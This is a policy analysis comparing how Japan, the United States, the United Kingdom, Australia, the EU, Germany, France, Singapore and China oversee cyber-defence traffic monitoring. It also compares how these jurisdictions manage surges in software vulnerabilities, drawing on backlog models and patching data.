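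Japan's government set up the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission in April 2026. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of parliament. In March the houses approved Hiroko Kondo, a former head of the Sapporo High Court, as chair, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Parliament OKs Govt's Reflationist BOJ Picks* (2026). The commission has the same legal form as Japan's competition authority, so ministers cannot tell it how to decide a case.

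The commission approves the copying of traffic in advance, inspects how officials handle the data and reports to parliament. It also approves action against attackers' servers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada considers its independence and effectiveness unclear, especially if the government gains more discretion to act early. Its legal position looks sound, and the choice of a former senior judge is reassuring. A greater weakness is that the commission inspects operations it has approved, so its members may be slow to conclude that they should have refused. It has not yet supervised any collection, so nobody can judge it on results.

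### The dispute over the Japanese law

Opponents of the bill objected mainly on privacy grounds. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa criticizes bill on active cyber defense for violating Constitution* (2025) reports that Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist lawmaker, told the lower house that the bill violated the secrecy of communications and the right to privacy. JCA-NET, a Japanese civil-society network, argued that it would also breach international law. Others feared that police would use the data to investigate ordinary crimes, according to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*. Even parties that voted for the law added a resolution demanding that the government use the law only for cyber defence. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

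The Japanese government replies that it will analyse only "mechanical data", under the supervision of an independent committee. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said in March that this took sufficient account of confidentiality and privacy. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* agrees and finds no compelling reason to expect constitutional infringements.

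The two sides differ partly over whether privacy is lost when the state copies a message or only when a person reads it. Copying a cable's traffic captures the content of messages, at least until software discards it. If privacy is lost only through reading, the Japanese filter prevents nearly all of the harm. If copying is enough, the filter only limits the damage, and the government has to show that the copying was necessary. The view that copying is enough seems closer to the wording of the constitution, which protects secrecy itself. But Japanese law has long allowed necessary limits on that right, such as wiretaps authorised by judges, so that view does not make every collection scheme unlawful.

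Japan's government cited comparable laws in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as precedents. The German precedent is weaker than it sounds, because in October 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found fault with the foreign intelligence service's power to search cross-border traffic for cyber threats. The court accepted the purpose of the searches, but ruled that the law did not do enough to filter out purely domestic communications and that the commission supervising the searches lacked court-like independence. It gave lawmakers until the end of 2026 to correct the law. Japan's act has detailed rules on both points, so it might have passed a similar review more easily.

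Hinako Sugiyama, in *Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law* (Just Security, 1 December 2026), presents the reform as a concrete chance for Japan to prove its commitment to the rule of law at home and abroad. The government is already considering whether to widen the collection powers, which are not yet in use, and this is the first real test of that commitment.

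### The proposal to monitor domestic traffic

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese government and the ruling parties began serious discussions on a revision that would allow monitoring of communications within Japan (*Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms*, 2026). Ruling-party members argue that cross-border traffic does not provide enough information to prevent attacks. In October, the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters had asked the government to consider using domestic data where foreign-related data prove insufficient.

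The next day a reporter asked the cybersecurity minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, whether domestic traffic would be included. Furukawa said the government was only about to start considering how to proceed, and raised three points:

- Bringing traffic from abroad into the law had itself raised many issues.
- The government could also learn more by getting more companies to join the council through which it shares threat information with operators.
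- Nobody yet knows what practical problems collection will bring, because it has not started.

Japan's government wants to loosen the secrecy of communications to fight cyberattacks, according to Sumikai's *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen* (2026), a German-language news report of 2 December. The minister gave no date for a bill.

The change has a technical justification. If an attacker abroad used a hijacked router in Osaka to attack a power company in Tokyo, the government could see the traffic from abroad to the router but not from the router to the company, so it might never connect the two. Volt Typhoon hid behind American home routers in the same way. However, nearly all the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, which suggests that the existing law will cover most attacks once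 it takes effect. This evidence is not conclusive, because the police counted traffic rather than damage and skilled attackers have the most reason to use a local address.

Collecting domestic traffic would intrude on privacy much more than collecting cross-border traffic, because domestic links carry messages between families, patients and doctors, and lawyers and clients. The act provides for a review about three years after collection begins. If the government waits for that review, it can see how often investigators can trace an attack no further than a Japanese router. If it can't wait that long, it could ask parliament for a narrower power that covers only traffic between a router already linked to an attack and the operators it contacts. Furukawa's second option would intrude on privacy the least, since operators can share what they see in their own networks without anyone copying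 traffic from a cable.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has also asked for a system through which the National Cybersecurity Office could detect suspicious traffic to private companies as well as government bodies. Much of the effect on privacy would depend on whether companies join by agreement, as they do for the American sensor programme CyberSentry. Even if a company agreed, its customers would not necessarily have consented to the monitoring.

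### Who approves, and who checks afterwards

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and a search without a judge's warrant is normally unreasonable. Two exceptions matter most for cyber defence. The first is consent. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2009 that the EINSTEIN system was lawful because federal employees see a notice about monitoring when they log in. The second covers information that a person has given to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the police need no warrant to record the numbers somebody dials. In 2018 it narrowed this rule by requiring a warrant for extended records of a mobile phone's location, but it has not decided how far that protection extends to logs of internet connections.

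Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive warrants, including those for intercepting communications or hacking into equipment. A minister decides that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews that decision. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff inspect the agencies afterwards, and a special tribunal hears complaints. Operators may monitor their own networks for security without a warrant.

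In Australia, three ministers must agree before the Australian Signals Directorate enters an operator's systems, but no judge is involved. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who is independent of the agencies and has strong powers to demand documents, reviews the operation later. Australian police, by contrast, need a warrant from a judge or a tribunal member to disrupt data used in serious crimes, a power they have had since 2021.

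China's constitution also protects the privacy of correspondence, with exceptions for state security and criminal investigations. In practice, the police and security agencies approve their own monitoring, and no independent body reviews it. The State Council, China's cabinet, must order or approve emergency restrictions on network traffic in a region. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised penalties sharply and widened the law's reach abroad, according to CISTEC, a Japanese export-control information centre.

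| Jurisdiction and power | Approval before | Review after | Notice to the people affected | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, copying cross-border traffic | Oversight commission | The same commission | Apparently none for people whose traffic is copied | Commission's reports to parliament |
| United States, FBI warrants | Judge | Courts, if someone brings a challenge | Reasonable efforts to tell the owner, sometimes after a delay | Announcements, at the Justice Department's choice |
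| United Kingdom, interception and hacking warrants | Minister, then judicial commissioner | Commissioner's inspectors and a tribunal | Only after a serious error, if in the public interest | Commissioner's annual report |
| Australia, entering an operator's systems | Three ministers | Inspector-General and a parliamentary committee | The operator, but not its customers | Annual report to parliament |
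| China, monitoring by security agencies | The agency itself | No independent body | Generally none | None |

Notifying the people affected is the weakest safeguard in every national model compared here. People who never learn that an agency copied their records cannot complain to a court or tribunal, so independent inspectors have to look for abuses on their behalf. Telling everyone would often be impossible, because the agency would first have to identify the people behind thousands of addresses, which would intrude on them further. Regular statistics would be more practical, such as how many records the filter kept, how many turned out to be harmless, and how many requests the approving body refused or changed.

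### Can approval keep up with automated attacks?

None of these governments seems to publish how long it usually takes to approve a defensive operation, but their laws allow faster action in emergencies. In the United States, the attorney general can start emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence but must apply to a special court within seven days. A British minister can issue an urgent warrant alone, but it ends unless a judicial commissioner approves it within three working days. Australian ministers can agree orally to an intervention, and Japanese officers can act against a server before they notify the commission.

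These limits are long compared with the speed of attacks. Mandiant's 2026 report found that the intruders who first break in now typically pass their access to a second group within 22 seconds. No minister, judge or analyst can intervene in that time. Only automatic defences that the operator has already switched on are fast enough, and operators seldom need government approval to block traffic on their own networks.

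Approval may not be the main delay in government operations. Recorded Future expects the biggest constraint on Japan's system to be connecting clues from victims, carriers and hosting companies quickly enough to identify a wider campaign. Takaichi wants infrastructure operators to report within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. If a report takes eight hours to arrive and analysts need six more, cutting the approval from two hours to one saves little. The 2021 Exchange server clean-up suggests the same. The judge approved it more than five weeks after Microsoft issued its patches, and the FBI probably spent much of that time finding infected servers and preparing the commands.

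Approval becomes the bottleneck when cases arrive in large numbers. If analysts asked Japan's commission to approve action against 2,000 addresses in one week, spending ten minutes on each would take 333 hours. Even that would allow little scrutiny. The members would either fall behind or approve requests without examining them properly.

#### Approving a class of actions in advance

Alternatively, the independent body can approve a narrow class of actions before an attack and check samples afterwards. The Exchange warrant came close to this model. It covered hundreds of servers, but its terms were narrow enough for the judge to understand exactly what agents would do to each machine.

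Broader approvals have a worse record. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court has approved yearly rules for choosing targets abroad, but not each target. There were about 268,000 targets in 2023, and that year the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had improperly searched the collected data more than 278,000 times, including for information about Americans. Justice Department reviewers found the improper searches and reported them to the court, but only after the fact.

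Opponents of class approval can also point out that the Fourth Amendment was a response to general warrants, which let British customs officers search any house for smuggled goods. An approval to act against "any suspicious server" would be the modern equivalent. Drafters can meet this objection by describing the class precisely enough that an engineer could test whether a machine belongs to it.

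Carriers, for example, might be allowed to block connections between infrastructure operators and any server running one identified control program, for at most 72 hours, after two separate tests confirm the program. The commission would review a random sample of these decisions each week. If 4 percent of 2,000 blocks were wrong, a sample of 50 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one mistake. The commission could then suspend the permission until engineers had corrected the tests. People affected by mistakes outside the sample would lose a connection for up to three days, so this method suits only steps that are easy to reverse.

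Copying traffic from a new cable, reading content and entering an operator's network should still need case-by-case approval, because these actions intrude more deeply and officials usually have time to ask. Approval to copy a cable's traffic can be given before an attack, since monitoring is meant to start before one.

Since 2011, Japan's internet providers have blocked child sexual abuse images under the criminal law's general necessity rule, using a list that a separate body maintains. When the government encouraged providers in 2018 to block three websites with pirated comics, lawyers objected that lost sales could not justify breaching the secrecy of communications, and an expert panel failed to agree on a law. The communications ministry's new panel on blocking cyberattacks now has to decide where such attacks fall between these two cases. The panel plans interim findings in early 2027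 and a full report later that year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

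## Testing the arrangements against a surge of vulnerabilities

An oversight commission with 2,000 requests to review in a week falls behind, like a software maker with 2,000 flaws to patch, because work arrives faster than people can finish it. A short formula gives the size of the backlog.

### How a backlog grows

Backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (arrivals per week − capacity per week) × t

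In an illustrative case, a maker starts with no backlog, receives 1,000 valid findings a week and can fix 600. The backlog grows by 400 a week and reaches 10,400 after 26 weeks. If the maker then hires enough engineers to fix 1,000 a week, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink. To clear it in another 26 weeks, the maker would have to fix 1,400 a week, more than twice its original capacity.

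Ranking helps because few flaws are dangerous. If 50 of the 1,000 weekly findings are dangerous and the ranking catches 90 percent of them, the maker fixes 45 at once. The ranking still misses five a week, or 130 over the half-year, and nobody knows which of the thousands of waiting flaws they are.

The catch rate may also fall as analysts get busier. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models ranking quality as 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1)) once load exceeds 1. Load is the number of findings divided by the number that analysts can assess, and γ measures how badly overload affects them. If analysts can assess 500 of 1,000 weekly findings, the load is 2. If γ is 0.5, quality falls to two thirds, and a 90 percent catch rate would drop to 60 percent. The maker would then miss 20 dangerous flaws a week instead of five. Nobody has measured γ in a real organisation, so the model supports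 the expectation that overload lowers the catch rate, but not any estimate of how much.

Records from software projects fit the formula fairly well. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, studied issue trackers, the public lists in which developers record bugs and other work. At Apache, which hosts many free software projects, about 94 percent of new issues joined queues in which work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Taking the most severe issues first would have cut the wait for critical ones by 227 days without extra staff. Reordering can protect a small urgent class, but it cannot reduce the total amount of work. These results come from replaying old records, and most of the issues were probably not security flaws.

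The effect of borrowing staff from other teams was much less predictable. Stucke estimated that, across five organisations, it would raise the share of critical work that teams could keep up with by 0 to 85 percentage points, depending on whether the borrowed staff knew the code and had time to spare.

The formula assumes a fixed capacity, but rich companies can increase theirs. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the companies in Project Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese companies, which had no access to Mythos Preview. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But Mosk could count only flaws that the makers had disclosed. Disclosures rose by about 470 a month, and at that rate the partners would need some 21 months to publish the 10,000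 serious flaws they reported finding. They may therefore have a backlog that outsiders cannot see.

### What makes the work grow

| Arrangement | Work grows with | Stage it relieves | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Reports | Validation and ranking | Distinct, valid reports outnumber what analysts can read |
| List of exploited flaws | Attackers' choice of flaws | Ranking before installation | Attackers strike before the flaw is on the list |
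| Patching duties on makers | Reports | Writing patches | Old products and unpaid maintainers |
| Standing duties and audits | Operators | Installation | Operators have no staff to comply |
| Orders to install a patch | Operators and flaws | Installation | No patch or no technician |
| Blocking lists | Attackers' domains | None; they limit harm after a break-in | New domains, or attacks that need no lookup |
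| Outside scanning | Operators, though software does most of it | Finding missing patches | Nobody acts on the results |
| Response teams and entry | Operators under attack at once | None; they help with recovery | Victims outnumber teams |
| Neutralisation | Attackers | None; it buys time for installation | Many groups hold the same exploit |

Speeding up one stage adds work at the next. If a clearinghouse validates twice as many flaws, makers have twice as many to patch, and operators later have more patches to install. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore proposes that open-source projects measure accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time, rather than candidate flaws per dollar. By that measure, a clearinghouse is far more useful if it sends a tested patch with each report.

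The extra work may also move to other companies. According to Mosk, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. More scrutiny is good for users of the other companies' code, but many of those companies have fewer engineers to deal with the reports.

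### Log4Shell: one flaw on millions of machines

In December 2021, a single flaw in Log4j, known as Log4Shell, overwhelmed defenders. Nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j, so operators and software makers had to search their own systems before they could patch anything. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to study major incidents, describes the aftermath in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

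The Apache project released a corrected version on 10 December. Researchers then found more flaws, and the project released three further versions by 28 December, so an operator that patched promptly might have had to do so four times in 18 days. On 17 December CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to act. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about a year's work for 20 people. The board found that responses on this scale delayed other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities.

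The burden on operators grows with the number of flaws multiplied by the number of affected machines, plus the time it takes to find those machines, so a count of flaws can badly understate the work. A strict order about one flaw also takes technicians away from the others, which is a good reason to issue few such orders.

By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The quick response may partly explain this, but the board could not establish that because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was largely voluntary. It called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer.

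### The US vulnerability database, 2024 to 2026

Among official bodies, NIST's National Vulnerability Database is the clearest example of the backlog formula. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to each entry, and security tools use those details to match flaws to equipment. A large backlog built up from early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog.

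NIST's 2025 pace was about 800 entries a week. By 18 November 2026, the year's total of new vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), or roughly 2,200 a week. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have added some 60,000 entries to the backlog in under eleven months.

NIST avoided that result by switching to the most urgent entries in April, when it also moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on 15 April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST had always put flaws on CISA's exploited list first, so none of them were in the backlog. It now aims to process them within one business day, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

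Ranking thus protected the small class of urgent flaws, as one would expect from Stucke's analysis. Operators with unusual equipment are more exposed. A flaw in a rare pump controller may stay in the lowest category until attackers use it, and until then the utility's scanning tool may not recognise the product. Users can email NIST to ask it to process a particular entry, but a utility must first know about the flaw.

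### Do deadlines speed up patching?

CISA's list of exploited flaws seems to speed up patching even among organisations that are not required to follow it. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used the security company Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations. The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Some of that gap reflects severity, because nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

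Federal agencies, which must meet the deadlines, do better still. They were 56 percent more likely than other organisations to fix critical listed flaws on time when the deadline was one week, and 63 percent more likely across all the deadlines. Overall, organisations met the deadline only 40 percent of the time. Bitsight sees only systems that face the internet and tracked about a fifth of the list, so its figures are weak evidence about controllers deep inside a plant.

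Edwards also found that large organisations patched faster than small ones. German organisations were the quickest in Europe and British ones relatively slow, even though fewer British organisations had such flaws. Germany's NIS2 law cannot explain the lead, because the data are from 2023, two years before it took effect. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) finds faster repair of critical flaws in regulated sectors such as health care and telecoms. It presumes regulation is the reason, but those sectors may also have larger security teams.

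Patching has since got slower. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses data from the security company Qualys, which counts every affected machine separately. Cases involving listed flaws rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, and the share still open after four weeks rose from 27 to 35 percent. By these figures, organisations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks, up from 216 million, but the number still open more than doubled. Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff or tools can close the gap without automated repair. Qualys sells security tools, and one bad year does not prove a permanent limit, but the data show that operators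 were falling behind before the 2026 surge.

Deadlines also cannot help before a patch exists. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found 59 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks before evidence of a patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days. The number depends on unreliable dates. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates on which somebody had published an exploit.

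### What exercises have tested

Recent government exercises in responding to attacks mostly tested decisions and coordination rather than repair work. On 10 and 11 June 2026 some 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe, which simulated an attack on railways and shipping, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). It was the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, which sets out who does what in a crisis. The Commission published its announcement on the last day of the exercise, too early to judge the results. ENISA based its lessons from the 2024 exercise partly on participants' assessments of themselves, which are weak evidence.

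American exercises in 2026 centred on a crisis over Taiwan. In July, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers of another simulation concluded that Washington must prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting open war (DiMolfetta 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such games can reveal confusion about who makes decisions, but not whether a utility with one technician could patch a firewall in three days.

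### Thousands of flaws in office software

Suppose researchers publish 3,000 flaws in office software within a month and attackers exploit 30 of them. Large software makers bundle their fixes, so an operator might face 40 updates rather than 3,000, and most office computers install updates automatically. The risk lies in email servers, firewalls and remote-access tools, where someone has to test the updates and restart the systems. Operators need to know quickly which 30 flaws matter, and some need pressure to act.

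The United States does well at identifying the 30. CISA publishes them, and federal agencies must fix them within days. Most private operators receive only the list and, if they ask for it, a free scan. Most of the makers with access to the strongest models are also in the United States. Mosk found that the number of those makers' flaws exploited within a month of disclosure did not change, while the share exploited fell by about two thirds, so the extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers.

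In the EU, makers would report the 30 exploited flaws to national teams within 24 hours, and national authorities could then issue binding instructions. Germany's BSI would not need to show a threat to national security to order an important operator to patch, but it oversees about 29,500 organisations and could not follow up many individual orders. France's strongest power belongs to the prime minister in a major crisis, and 30 flaws in office software would probably not count as one. European makers would find it harder to discover the flaws first, because the strongest AI tools come from abroad. An EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published by the Council of the EU in 2026, acknowledges this dependence. ENISA (2026) has given national authorities initial recommendations on machine-speed attacks and plans to expand them.

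Britain could spread warnings and block known malicious sites for many networks at once. It could not yet order an operator to patch, and the pending power to direct operators may not cover attacks by ordinary criminals. Australian operators that follow the Essential Eight would already have to patch internet-facing services within 48 hours, but nobody seems to have published how many meet that deadline. The Australian government's emergency orders depend on an incident at a particular asset, so they are better suited to a crisis at one company than to slow patching at many.

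Japan's ministers could tell makers which flaws to fix first but could not order operators to install the patches. Singapore's Commissioner of Cybersecurity can order updates in a serious incident, and the country has few enough operators for staff to check each one. China's two-day reporting rule would bring all 3,000 flaws to the ministry. Once officials had found the 30, they could press state-controlled operators to patch them, though the state's record of patching speed is not public.

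### A flaw in equipment that operators cannot patch quickly

Another scenario is a single flaw in a widely used pump controller. The maker needs nine months to write and test a patch, and each plant must then stop its pumps to install it. Clearinghouses and rankings help little because there is only one flaw to handle. Governments have to find the owners, tell them how to shield the equipment, and make sure they do it.

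Japan's register of operators' important systems should eventually give it the best means of finding the owners of vulnerable systems, although it will cover only about 250 companies. Officials elsewhere would depend on manufacturers' sales records, external scans and trade bodies. The Log4j response shows that this search can take a long time, although a physical controller is easier to find than a hidden piece of code.

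Governments could order operators to shield equipment most quickly where the law does not require an attack to have started. Germany's BSI can order the most important operators to take steps to prevent an incident. The US pipeline regulator could also act within weeks, as it did after the Colonial attack, but no US agency could give the same order to water utilities. Britain would have to rely on advice and existing duties until its new power to issue directions takes effect.

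Australia's home affairs minister could act only once an incident had occurred or was imminent, and sending in the Australian Signals Directorate would do little about a missing patch. France and Singapore could both impose emergency measures in response to a sufficiently grave threat, and Singapore could check its operators more easily because it has few of them. China's ministry would hear of the flaw early enough to warn operators long before a patch existed.

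Shielding usually means separating the controllers from office networks and the internet. Separate networks reportedly protected Littleton's operational technology, which is encouraging evidence for this approach. Faghani's simulation gives a more mixed result. In a network built around a few heavily connected hubs, weakening the links by 60 percent left the measure of system-wide risk at 0.83, while doubling repair capacity brought it to 0.66. Faghani's abstract nevertheless claims that separation can work better than faster repair in such networks. The simulation's parameters are invented, so the practical advice is to separate controllers while no patch is available and to patch them when one is.

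### Attacks on many small utilities at once

Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single week of July 2026. By October, attacks on key industrial sites were "raising alarm bells" (Jones, 2026, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks*). A larger wave might hit 400 small utilities in a week. If a country had 30 response teams and each visit took three days, the teams would need about 40 days to help them all. If 320 of the utilities could restore their own backups, as Braham did, the teams could help the other 80 in about eight days. Preparation by the utilities can therefore matter more than the number of teams.

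The United States is the most exposed country in this comparison because most of its roughly 45,000 small water systems fall outside both federal security duties and voluntary networks. The rural monitoring service that started in August could detect the same attack at many utilities, but no one has measured its effect yet.

Germany has more than 5,000 water suppliers, most of them too small for the strictest duties. The BSI's mobile team and the EU's small reserve could reach only a few of them. In France, a single domain order could protect many utilities, provided that the attack threatened national security and relied on a malicious domain. Japan has more than a thousand water utilities, far more than the number of operators it has designated across all sectors. Its police could disable the attacker's servers if there were only a few, but an attacker who used a different server for each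 victim would avoid most of the disruption.

Britain has fewer than two dozen large regional water companies, so this kind of wave would more likely hit councils or medical practices, many of which may use the state's protective DNS service. In Australia, ministers would probably have to consider each utility separately before sending in ASD, so it could not step in to handle hundreds of simultaneous incidents. Singapore has one national water agency, so attackers would have no small utilities to target, but a single break-in could affect the whole country.

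China could use the State Council's power to restrict network traffic in a region. That might stop attacks on many utilities at once, but it would also cut off hospitals, shops and the utilities' own remote controls.

### Strengths and weak points by country

In this table, "None" means there seems to be no public evidence of how the arrangement performs. A law's text can show whether a power exists, but not whether it works.

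| Jurisdiction | Main strength in a surge | Evidence | Main weak point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Short list of exploited flaws, with deadlines for agencies | Agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than others did | No general duty to patch, and thousands of tiny utilities | Failed water rule of 2023; attacks in Minnesota in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Blocking for many networks at once | Counts of refused lookups, but not of attacks prevented | No general power to order a fix | Government's own admission; slow patching in 2023 |
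| Australia | Orders and entry as a last resort | None: no known use of entry | Emergency powers need an incident | Law's text; users told the 2026 review that the act is too slow |
| Japan | Register of operators' important systems | None: registration is under way | No power to order a patch | Law's text |
| European Union | Early reports of exploited flaws from makers | None: the duty began in September 2026 | Small reserve for many victims | Budget of €36 million over three years |
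| Germany | Orders to patch without a national security threat | None for the orders; fast patching in 2023 came before the present law | Small suppliers outside the duties | Size thresholds in the law |
| France | Domain blocking through providers | None | Strong powers only for grave threats | Law's text |
| Singapore | Close work with a few operators | Eleven-month operation with four telecoms companies | Experts tied up for long periods | More than 100 defenders in that operation |
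| China | Orders to operators that the state controls | None | Reports of every flaw, however minor | Law's text; no public data on the ministry's workload |

The American row has the most evidence partly because American agencies and companies publish the most. CISA's list is public, so Bitsight and Verizon could measure how organisations around the world respond to it. Other governments could make similar scrutiny possible by publishing how many operators patched each urgent flaw and how long they took.
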